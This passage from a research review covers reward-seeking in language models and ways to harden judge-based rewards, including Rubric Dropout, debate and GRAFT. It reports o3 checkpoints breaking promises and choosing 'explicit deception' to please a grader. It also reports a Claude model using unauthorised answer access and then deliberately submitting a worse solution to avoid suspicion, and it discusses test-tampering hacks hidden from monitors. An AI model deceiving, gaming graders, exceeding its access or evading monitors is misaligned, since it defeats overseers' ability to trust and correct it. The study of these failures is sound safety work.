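| Average of all 14 sets | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

These probabilities describe confidence that the gap grew, not how much it grew. They account for the limited number of responses but not for chance differences in fine-tuning. The researchers fine-tuned each copy only once, though when they repeated one setting five times on a smaller model, the rates differed by at most 6 points. The bigger limitation is that there was only one o3 run, and another might show a different trend.

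The average trend is convincing, but it did not hold in every setting. On the ethical dilemmas, the gap between the grader and users probably shrank, and the evidence from the agent exercises is weak. The researchers don't know why. The model may seek reward less in those settings, or it may fail to recall what it learned from the documents.

The grader gap grew, while the gaps between other parties, such as users and the leadership, changed comparatively little. If later checkpoints were simply better at absorbing documents and following whatever they contain, those other gaps should have grown as well. Later checkpoints also mention the documents more often in their reasoning, so the grader gap might have grown because they recall the documents better while they work. When the researchers repeated the analysis using only responses whose reasoning recalled a preference correctly, the grader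 gap still grew, with a probability of at least 0.997 for each pairing, though this removed nearly all of the early checkpoint's responses on most tasks.

A model that becomes a better programmer may pay more attention to anything related to code, and a code grader may be more closely related to code than a user or an executive is. Højmark and colleagues suggest testing this by setting the grader against Python's official style guide, but they have not yet done so.

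### Promises kept for the grader

Because a preference for one kind of quotation mark is harmless, the researchers repeated the experiment with documents about honesty. In one version, the grader rewarded finishing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other version swapped these preferences.

The test was a programming task that the model could finish only by using a restricted tool. To get the access it needed, the model had to promise a supervisor that it would never use that tool. It then had to either break its promise or fail the task.

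| Checkpoint | Broke the promise, grader rewards completion | Broke the promise, grader rewards honesty | Grader gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint had broken its promise at close to the 87% rate even before it read any documents. Apparently it already behaved as if finishing the task mattered most, so reading that the grader rewarded completion changed little. Most of the gap comes from the drop to 9% when it read that the grader rewarded honesty, even though the same documents described a leadership that wanted the task finished.

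The early checkpoint broke its promise much less often after reading either set of documents. The researchers suspect that so much text about honesty made honesty more prominent in general. This would affect how often each copy broke its promise, but it is less of a problem for the gap between them, because both copies read about honesty. In a second test, the model faced bad consequences unless it falsified a report to a regulator. The gap was again small for the early checkpoint and large for the late one.

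Some of the late checkpoint's reasoning closely matches what Cotra described. In one transcript, which the researchers picked as an illustration, the model recalled that the leadership treated any broken commitment as a serious failure. It then decided that the grader would not pass an honest admission of failure, because the tests would fail. It wrote, "This is explicit deception: a broken promise with the supervisor", but went ahead with the deception to get the score.

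These checkpoints had none of the safety training that developers normally add before releasing a model. Such training would probably make a model break fewer promises, but the 9% figure suggests that this could happen without a change in the model's aims. The model could learn that graders reward honesty and act honestly for as long as it believes this. Højmark and colleagues cite an earlier study by some of the same researchers, *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), in which training against covert misbehaviour generalised significantly worse when the model was more aware of its graders. The tendency to act on beliefs about the grader can also appear in publicly released models, such as the unmodified gpt-oss-120b, which had a gap of 33 points.

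The grader gap is the same whether a model values the grader's approval for its own sake or seeks it to protect some other aim, for instance by avoiding changes to itself. The difference matters for Cotra's argument about takeover, because a model of the second kind has no reason to please graders once they can no longer affect that aim. *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, which Apollo Research published in October 2026, is about the kind of reasoning such a model would need.

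Turner could accept nearly all of these results. Turner's "reward optimizer" reliably chooses reward over completing the task when it can get only one. A model that changes its quotation marks to suit a grader still writes a working program, and one that breaks a promise does so to finish its task. The results are evidence against the idea that reward produces only narrow habits, but they don't establish that reward has become any model's main goal.

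### Grader awareness in Claude models

In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), an earlier study, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic used synthetic documents to give a model beliefs about what reward models prefer, including their errors. Højmark and colleagues write that the model generalised from these beliefs and acted on them. The study is evidence of what a model can do when it knows its grader's errors, but because the researchers supplied that knowledge, it provides little evidence of how often models acquire it in ordinary training.

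According to the system card, a report that Anthropic published with Claude Opus 4.8, early snapshots of the model speculated during ordinary training about what a grader would probably check and adapted their work to suit. Anthropic also used a monitor that reads the model's internal activity, which found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where the prompt did not mention grading and the model wrote nothing about it.

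Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 reports that the model represented environments with easily exploited graders differently from others, and that both this distinction and unspoken reasoning about graders grew during training. Most of this awareness of graders seemed to be a passive belief that something would grade the work, but in some cases the model seemed to be acting deliberately to satisfy the grader.

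Anthropic then weakened the model's internal representation of the grader while the model worked. The model earned less reward and did less of certain things that graders encouraged, so the representation did influence its behaviour. The effects were mostly superficial changes in style and presentation. The representation was also less active in ordinary use than in the training environments where it affected behaviour.

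Anthropic's result supports the o3 results with a different method and a different company's models. It is weaker evidence of reward-seeking, because a model can be aware of a grader without trying to satisfy it. The mostly stylistic effects also suggest a milder tendency than the one in the o3 checkpoints, though the comparison is imperfect because Anthropic suppressed awareness of the grader and did not change what the model believed the grader wanted.

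A single incident in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model, comes closer to Cotra's forecast. The model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers for a task, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". A habit of copying answers would not explain the change, which required the model to anticipate how its work would look to someone else.

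### From code graders to judges

None of these experiments used a judge to train a model on a task that cannot be checked automatically and then measured reward-seeking. The synthetic documents described automatic graders of code, and almost all the tests involved programming. Højmark and colleagues limit their conclusions to the kinds of task they tested, and suggest that a model trained on conversations might be most aware of its grader in conversations.

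Reward-seeking may be less common under a judge. Programming tasks often contain obvious clues about how they will be graded, such as a folder of tests, which is partly why the researchers chose them. A request for medical advice usually contains no such clues. Anthropic found that grader awareness was concentrated in certain coding environments. In addition, if the judge has the same bias on every prompt, the policy can get most of the available reward from a simple habit, such as writing longer answers, and gains little by thinking about the judge.

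Rubrics differ from prompt to prompt and the policy doesn't see them, so a policy that can guess their contents can score higher. In Mahmoud and colleagues' medical runs, showing the model the criteria raised its score far more than training it with the weak judge did. A policy that could infer what a rubric was likely to contain might get much of that gain. Training therefore rewards predicting what the judge will look for, which is close to reward-seeking by definition. It is also close to predicting what a good answer should contain, and the two differ only where the rubric or the judge is wrong.

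A developer could apply the same method to a model trained with judges. One copy would learn that judges reward confident conclusions and that readers want to know about doubts, and the other would learn the reverse. If the first copy wrote more confident research reports than the second, and this gap grew at later checkpoints, that would be good evidence that training with judges had taught the model to seek their approval. If both copies' reports were equally overconfident, the overconfidence would more likely be a habit.

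A null result would be harder to interpret. Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents and training many times before the method worked reliably, and models recalled the implanted facts less often in some complex tasks. A long research task might therefore produce a small gap because the model didn't recall those facts. More capable models may also detect that their beliefs have been altered and hide the preferences that the method is meant to reveal.

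## Methods for making judge rewards harder to exploit

A stronger judge makes fewer mistakes for a policy to exploit, but it costs more to run and the policy may still learn to fool it. Retraining a judge on known bad answers helped against near-empty responses but did little against unfamiliar ones. Researchers have therefore also tried changing which criteria count towards the reward, who writes them, who helps the judge, and which parts of the model learn from a suspicious response.

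### Scoring a random part of the rubric

In ordinary rubric training, the judge applies the same criteria each time a prompt comes up, and many criteria are generic. If thousands of rubrics reward a "well-organized" response, a policy can earn that credit on all of them by opening each answer with a tidy bulleted summary, whatever the rest contains. *Rubric Dropout* describes such a criterion as a stable target. Once the policy finds an easy way to satisfy it, every later training step reinforces the shortcut.

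The researchers, led by Minglai Yang at Scale AI, borrowed their remedy from a standard technique called dropout, which switches off random units of a neural network during training so that the network can't rely on any one of them. They do the same to criteria. At each step they leave a random fraction $f$ of the rubric out of the reward, always keeping at least three criteria:

$$\tilde R = \frac{\sum_k m_k\, w_k\, g_k}{\sum_k m_k\, w_k}$$

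Here $m_k$ is 1 if criterion $k$ counts at this step and 0 if not, $w_k$ is its weight, and $g_k$ is the judge's verdict. The judge still grades the whole rubric in one call, so the method needs no extra judge calls.

All the responses to a prompt must be scored on the same subset of criteria, because GRPO compares them with each other. Suppose two identical responses meet the first three of six equally weighted criteria and miss the other three. If the first response were scored on criteria 1 to 3 and the second on criteria 4 to 6, they would get rewards of 1.0 and 0, and GRPO would reinforce the first and discourage the second. When both are scored on the same subset, they always get the same reward.

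Dropout does not change which responses come out ahead on average. Let $d_k$ be the response's verdict on criterion $k$ minus the group's average verdict, so that its lead over the group on the full rubric is $u = \sum_k w_k d_k$. If chance alone decides whether each criterion stays, the lead under dropout has

$$\text{mean} = (1-f)\,u, \qquad \text{variance} = f(1-f)\sum_k w_k^2 d_k^2$$

GRPO's standardisation of rewards removes the factor $(1-f)$, which is the same for every response. Dropout also adds noise, especially to a lead that depends on a single criterion. Suppose one response leads by 4 points on one criterion and another leads by 1 point on each of four. At a 50% dropout rate, both have an average lead of 2, but the standard deviation is 2 for the first and 1 for the second. Noise slows learning, so the policy should pick up single-criterion shortcuts more slowly than broad improvements.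 The researchers offer this as intuition, not as an established explanation.

### Requirements that appear more than once

Machine-written rubrics often contain overlapping criteria. One rubric in the training data concerns the age at which children get nursemaid's elbow, a common injury. Three of its 16 criteria require the response to explain that the injury becomes rare after about age 5, and one of the three also requires a section titled "Upper Age Limit". If dropout removes one of these criteria, the other two still reward the same text.

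When a rubric states a requirement $r$ times and dropout removes each copy independently with probability $f$, it removes every copy with probability $f^r$. For three copies at a 50% rate, this happens 12.5% of the time, or 10% if dropout removes exactly 8 of the 16 criteria. A variant called Block Dropout groups criteria with similar wording before training and keeps or drops each group as a unit, so it removes the whole requirement 50% of the time.

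### A slower decline

The researchers trained Qwen3 models of three sizes on medical and science rubrics, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs 20 times as much per token, graded the policy on prompts and rubrics it had not trained on. The prompts were the 1,000 medical prompts of HealthBench-Hard and 368 questions from ResearchQA, a test of scientific question answering.

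Without dropout, the reference score of the 8-billion-parameter policy on HealthBench-Hard peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then fell, while the training judge's score for the same responses rose to 72%. On the science task, the reference score without dropout fell 21.5 points from its peak, to about 46% at step 600. With 50% dropout, it still fell 16.4 points, to about 53%. The table gives the average reference score over steps 400 to 600, after the peak.

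| Field and policy size | No dropout | 30% dropout | 50% dropout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical, 8B | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| Medical, 4B | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| Medical, 1.7B | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
| Science, 8B | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| Science, 4B | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| Science, 1.7B | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

The science gains at 8 billion parameters are the most convincing because they are large and appear at both dropout rates. The medical gains may be chance. Nearly every figure comes from a single run, and when the researchers repeated the 4-billion-parameter medical run with 50% independent dropout, the score fell from 26.2 to 23.1, no better than without dropout. Block Dropout beat independent dropout by 0.8 to 2.8 points in all six comparisons, but the 2.8-point gain is over the run that scored 23.1. Both Block Dropout runs in that setting scored slightly below 26.2.

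Dropout hardly raised the medical peak, which was 31.5% with a 50% dropout rate. A developer who could check often with the stronger judge might do about as well without dropout by stopping at the peak. Dropout is more useful to a developer who can't tell when the peak has passed, because it reduces the damage from training past it.

Dropout mostly improved the substance of the responses. At step 600, the policy trained with 50% dropout met 55.9% of the science criteria that asked for a comparison, according to the reference judge, compared with 41.9% for the policy trained without dropout. Late in the science run without dropout, every response reached the length limit, and much of the text was repeated headers and placeholder lists. Dropping 60% of criteria did slightly worse than dropping none, perhaps because the remaining criteria no longer covered everything that makes an answer good.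 Giving extra weight to the criteria that best separate the responses in a group also did worse than ordinary training, possibly because those are the criteria the policy is just learning to game.

Dropout left most of the undeserved credit in place. Over steps 400 to 600, the share of medical criteria that the training judge credited but the reference judge rejected was 40.4% without dropout and 37.2% with dropout at the 50% rate. *RubricArmor* (2026) points out that dropout does not fix the rubric's defects, and proposes repairing them before training.

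### Changing what the rubric asks for

A rubric can also change as the policy changes. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to compare the current policy's responses with those of an earlier version and turn the differences into new criteria. Suppose a user asks how to test for carbon dioxide, and the only criterion is that the response mentions limewater turning milky. A response that adds an irrelevant fact about solubility still gets full marks. Comparing it with a response that leaves the fact out makes the padding easy to see, and the model can then write a criterion against it.

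At each step, the model compares eight pairs of responses per prompt and suggests new criteria. The researchers merge suggestions that overlap, then add what remains to the existing rubric. Some of the new criteria were aimed at gaming, such as one against "over-specification and over-enumeration". The researchers also prove that the error in each training update is at most proportional to the total weight of the criteria missing from the rubric. The proof assumes that true quality is a weighted sum of criteria, an assumption that the results with medical rubrics make doubtful.

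The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 3,400 general and scientific prompts with rubrics written by people. On AlpacaEval, where a judge compares a model's responses with another model's, training on the human rubrics raised the win rate from 30.0% to 46.4%, and adding the new criteria raised it to 55.0%. After a correction for length, the three win rates are 28.2%, 28.0% and 30.4%, so most of the apparent gain came from longer answers. Accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions with known answers, rose from 34.7% to 36.2% with the human rubrics and to 38.1% with the new criteria. These gains in quality are modest, and the researchers did not track whether a training score diverged from a reference score.

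A simpler approach is to add criteria against faults that people have already seen. *AdvancedIF* used a fixed set of such criteria while training Llama 4 Maverick to follow complicated instructions, and tested the model on its own benchmark and two public ones, IFEval and MultiChallenge. These criteria are easy to apply and understand, but somebody has to notice each fault first. Rezaei and colleagues found that a fixed list of general requirements did about as well as new criteria on AlpacaEval after the length correction, but worse on most of their other tests.

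*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* introduces ProRubric, a method that sorts the scoring criteria into two to five parts that follow the stages of a medical consultation. A part counts only if the response meets all its criteria and avoids every fault listed in its "failure clause", such as delaying urgent care. Adding a needless high-risk test to an answer lowered the reward by 5.8 points under ProRubric but barely changed it under an ordinary weighted sum.

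ProRubric also slowed the decline but did not stop it. In one set of runs, the score on the physicians' criteria fell from 55.8 to 35.9 within 50 steps for the policy trained with the ordinary reward, while ProRubric's policy was still at 50.3. By the end of training, ProRubric's policy had fallen to 35.3 and the ordinary one to 23.8. The decline probably continued because the reward still adds its parts together, so the policy can gain by writing more.

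A judge is unnecessary for criteria that a program can check. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* first uses programs to check those criteria, then shows the judge only the evidence needed for each remaining one, which leaves less irrelevant text that could sway the verdict.

### Training the judge and the rubric writer together

Most of these methods leave the judge unchanged. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) instead presents Rubric-ARM, a system that trains the judge together with the model that writes the rubrics. It learns from pairs of responses labeled to show which is better. The rubric writer produces criteria from the prompt, and the judge uses them to choose between the two responses. A choice that matches the label counts as a success for both models.

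Training the rubric writer and the judge at the same time is unstable because each model's task keeps changing as the other learns, so the researchers alternate. They first hold the rubric writer fixed and reward the judge for correct choices, then hold the judge fixed and reward the rubric writer when its criteria lead the judge to the right choice. Training the rubric writer first in each round lowered the average score on tests of judging from 74.8 to 72.4, probably because a poor judge gives the writer a noisy signal.

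One test question is whether a thumb war is violent. The preferred response says it is a harmless game, and the other discusses armed conflict at length. An older judge without a rubric chose the response about armed conflict. Rubric-ARM first wrote a rule that the response must address thumb wars, and then chose correctly. It averaged 74.8 across the judging tests, compared with 70.1 for a similar system whose two parts were trained separately on examples.

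Xu and colleagues then used Rubric-ARM to train Qwen2.5-7B. The judge compared each response with a baseline response in both orders, to guard against position bias. After GRPO training, the policy averaged 55.4 on tests of instruction-following and general preference, up from 46.8. A policy trained with another reasoning judge, RM-R1, reached 52.3.

These results show that a better judge produced a better policy on the benchmarks, but not that the judge was harder to exploit. Xu and colleagues did not track a reference score over a long training run. The judge and rubric writer also stayed fixed while the policy trained, so a policy could still learn to exploit their remaining mistakes. Both models learn to reproduce the labels, so they will also learn any preference for flattery or length that the labels contain.

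### A critic that argues against the response

Another way to help a weak judge is to show it an opposing argument. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a policy from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash class on maths problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. In their debate set-up, the policy first writes a solution and then, in a second role, a critique of it. The judge reads both and votes eight times on whether the solution's answer is correct. If six votes favour the solution, the solver gets a reward of 0.75 and the critic gets 0.25, so each gains only at the other's expense.

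Without the critic, the training score rose while the policy's accuracy and the judge's ability to recognise correct answers both fell. Adding the critic kept the judge's verdicts reliable for much longer, and the policy kept its best accuracy. Its peak accuracy was also slightly higher, at 74.7% compared with 72.6% without the critic. Training on the known answers reached 77.3%, so adding the critic closed about 45% of the gap.

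The critic can also exploit the judge. In early experiments its critiques kept getting longer, and it won on almost every prompt because the judge favoured length. Limiting critiques to 150 words prevented this but also stopped the critic from explaining complicated errors. Kenton and colleagues think debate will probably lead to judge hacking unless developers restrict the players.

### Deleting what detected hacks taught the model

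A developer might instead use a monitor, a program or model that looks for hacking, and take away reward whenever it finds any. But the policy also learns from the penalty what the monitor misses. A penalty for copying sources, for instance, led policies to refuse questions instead. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) presents GRAFT, a method that uses the monitor without changing the reward. GRAFT builds on gradient routing, which Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) developed to confine what a network learns from certain data to chosen parts of the network.

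GRAFT freezes the original model and adds two small sets of parameters, called "retain" and "forget". The policy writes its responses with both sets switched on. If a monitor flags a response as a hack, training updates only the forget set, at double strength. Otherwise, training updates both. GRAFT also trains the retain set by itself on separate tasks, so that it learns to work alone. After training, the forget set is deleted, which ideally removes the hacking.

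In the experiment, Qwen3-8B played an arithmetic game in which it had to combine given numbers to reach a target, then return both its solution and the test that checked it. The model could cheat by replacing the test with one that always passed, removing the rule that it must use each number once, or substituting an easier problem. The monitor detected only the cheating that used an always-passing test.

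When the researchers penalised flagged responses, the model stopped replacing the test but removed the rule about numbers in about 26% of responses. A developer relying on the monitor would have seen no hacking. Under GRAFT, the complete model cheated in up to 38% of responses. After the researchers deleted the forget set, it cheated in 1.6%, compared with 4.7% before reinforcement learning. Its solve rate was also about 16 percentage points higher in a version of the game that made cheating impossible. When the researchers deleted one set without routing the flagged responses first, the model still cheated about 22% of the time, so the routing was essential.

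GRAFT probably worked here because the policy could already earn full reward with the cheat that the monitor detected, so it had little reason to find others. In six toy tasks with a much smaller model, the policy did learn undetected hacks alongside detected ones, and deleting the forget set usually removed both. In an addition task, however, the final model hacked about 60% of the time when the researchers swapped which words the monitor could detect. They suspect that the forget set absorbs something that different hacks have in common, but their evidence is weak.

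GRAFT may also remove useful skills that end up in the forget set, and it often did worse on the real task than a penalty did. If every response is a hack, the policy has no legitimate responses to learn from.

In a separate experiment, Qwen3-32B learned by imitating recorded coding sessions. Half of the sessions contained hacks, and only a fifth of the hacks were labelled. When prompted to hack, the model trained with GRAFT hacked on none of 99 tasks, while the untrained model hacked on roughly 30%. Without that prompt, most of the methods tested led to little hacking, so GRAFT had no clear advantage.

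Nobody has yet shown that GRAFT works when judges give the rewards or act as monitors. In all the reinforcement-learning experiments, programs supplied the reward and the monitors followed simple rules with deliberate blind spots. The policies had at most 8 billion parameters and completed each task in a single response. The researchers chose tasks in which penalties were known to backfire, so the results don't show how often penalties backfire in practice.

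A monitor may not be necessary. *Can steering vectors drive gradient routing?* describes starting one of the two parameter sets in a state associated with hacking, so that it attracts the updates related to hacking by itself. This suppressed about 63% of the hacking, while earlier methods that used labelled examples suppressed nearly all of it.

### What each method assumes

| Method | What it depends on | What the policy was trained to do |
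|---|---|---|
| Rubric Dropout | Shortcuts that satisfy only some criteria | Answer medical and science questions |
| New criteria during training | A model that can spot faults by comparing responses | Answer general and scientific questions |
| Criteria against known faults | Someone who has already seen the fault | Follow complicated instructions |
| Rubric-ARM | Mostly reliable preference labels | Follow instructions and write preferred responses |
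| Debate | A critic that can find errors and a judge that can recognise them | Solve maths problems |
| GRAFT | A monitor that catches some hacks, and undetected hacks that resemble them | Solve arithmetic puzzles and toy tasks |

Rubric Dropout has the fewest requirements, but a developer still needs a better judge, with different blind spots, to check whether it is working. GRAFT needs only a monitor that recognises some bad work, not a judge that can recognise good work. Such a monitor is much easier to provide for tasks such as research reports, where a program can detect an invented reference but not a one-sided conclusion. It is unknown whether removing the habit of inventing references would also remove the one-sidedness.

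A developer could also combine these methods by using programs to check the criteria that can be checked automatically, dropping some of the other criteria at random, and using a monitor for GRAFT. None of these studies tested such a combination.

### A model that reasons about its grader

All of these methods were designed mainly for policies that find exploits by chance and repeat them. Højmark and colleagues found that some models also act on what they believe the grader rewards. These models may evade defences that work against learned habits.

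Rubric Dropout would probably do little to stop a model that has worked out how to make the judge credit every criterion, perhaps by claiming convincingly to have met them all. Such a model gets full marks whichever criteria are dropped. On average, dropout only scales each response's lead by a constant factor, so the most rewarding strategy stays roughly the same. Dropout does make shortcuts harder to learn by trial and error, but this matters less for a model that can find them by reasoning.

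New criteria would force the model being trained to adapt, but they could also reveal which faults the graders now detect. The criteria can only cover faults that the model writing them detects, so the most rewarding faults would be the ones it misses. Rubric-ARM would leave fewer grading errors to exploit, but the model being trained would still gain as much from each one it found.

Debate has better prospects, because the critic is the same model as the policy and improves along with it. If the policy learns a new way to mislead the judge, the critic can recognise the trick and is rewarded for exposing it. This works best in mathematics, where the critic can point to a definite error. On questions of economics or public policy, Cotra's objection about persuasive arguments still applies, and a critic that understands the judge could be just as misleading as the policy.

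GRAFT removes one reason to deceive, because the policy gets no extra reward for hiding hacks from the monitor. It still rewards hacks that the monitor misses. If a model expected monitoring and hid its hacks for some other reason, those hacks would therefore still shape the parameters that the developer keeps.

But GRAFT might also remove the tendency to seek reward, if the model learns that tendency mainly from hacks the monitor detects. A little evidence suggests that the forget set learns more than specific tricks. On a different set of coding problems, the complete model hacked 39.6% of the time, compared with 11.5% before reinforcement learning and 9.9% after the researchers deleted the forget set. The complete model hacked mostly by writing the expected answers into its code, which it could not have done in the arithmetic game. In most other prompt formats the researchers tried, however,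 the hacking did not carry over. Højmark and colleagues' experiment could settle the question by measuring how strongly the model sides with its grader before and after the deletion.
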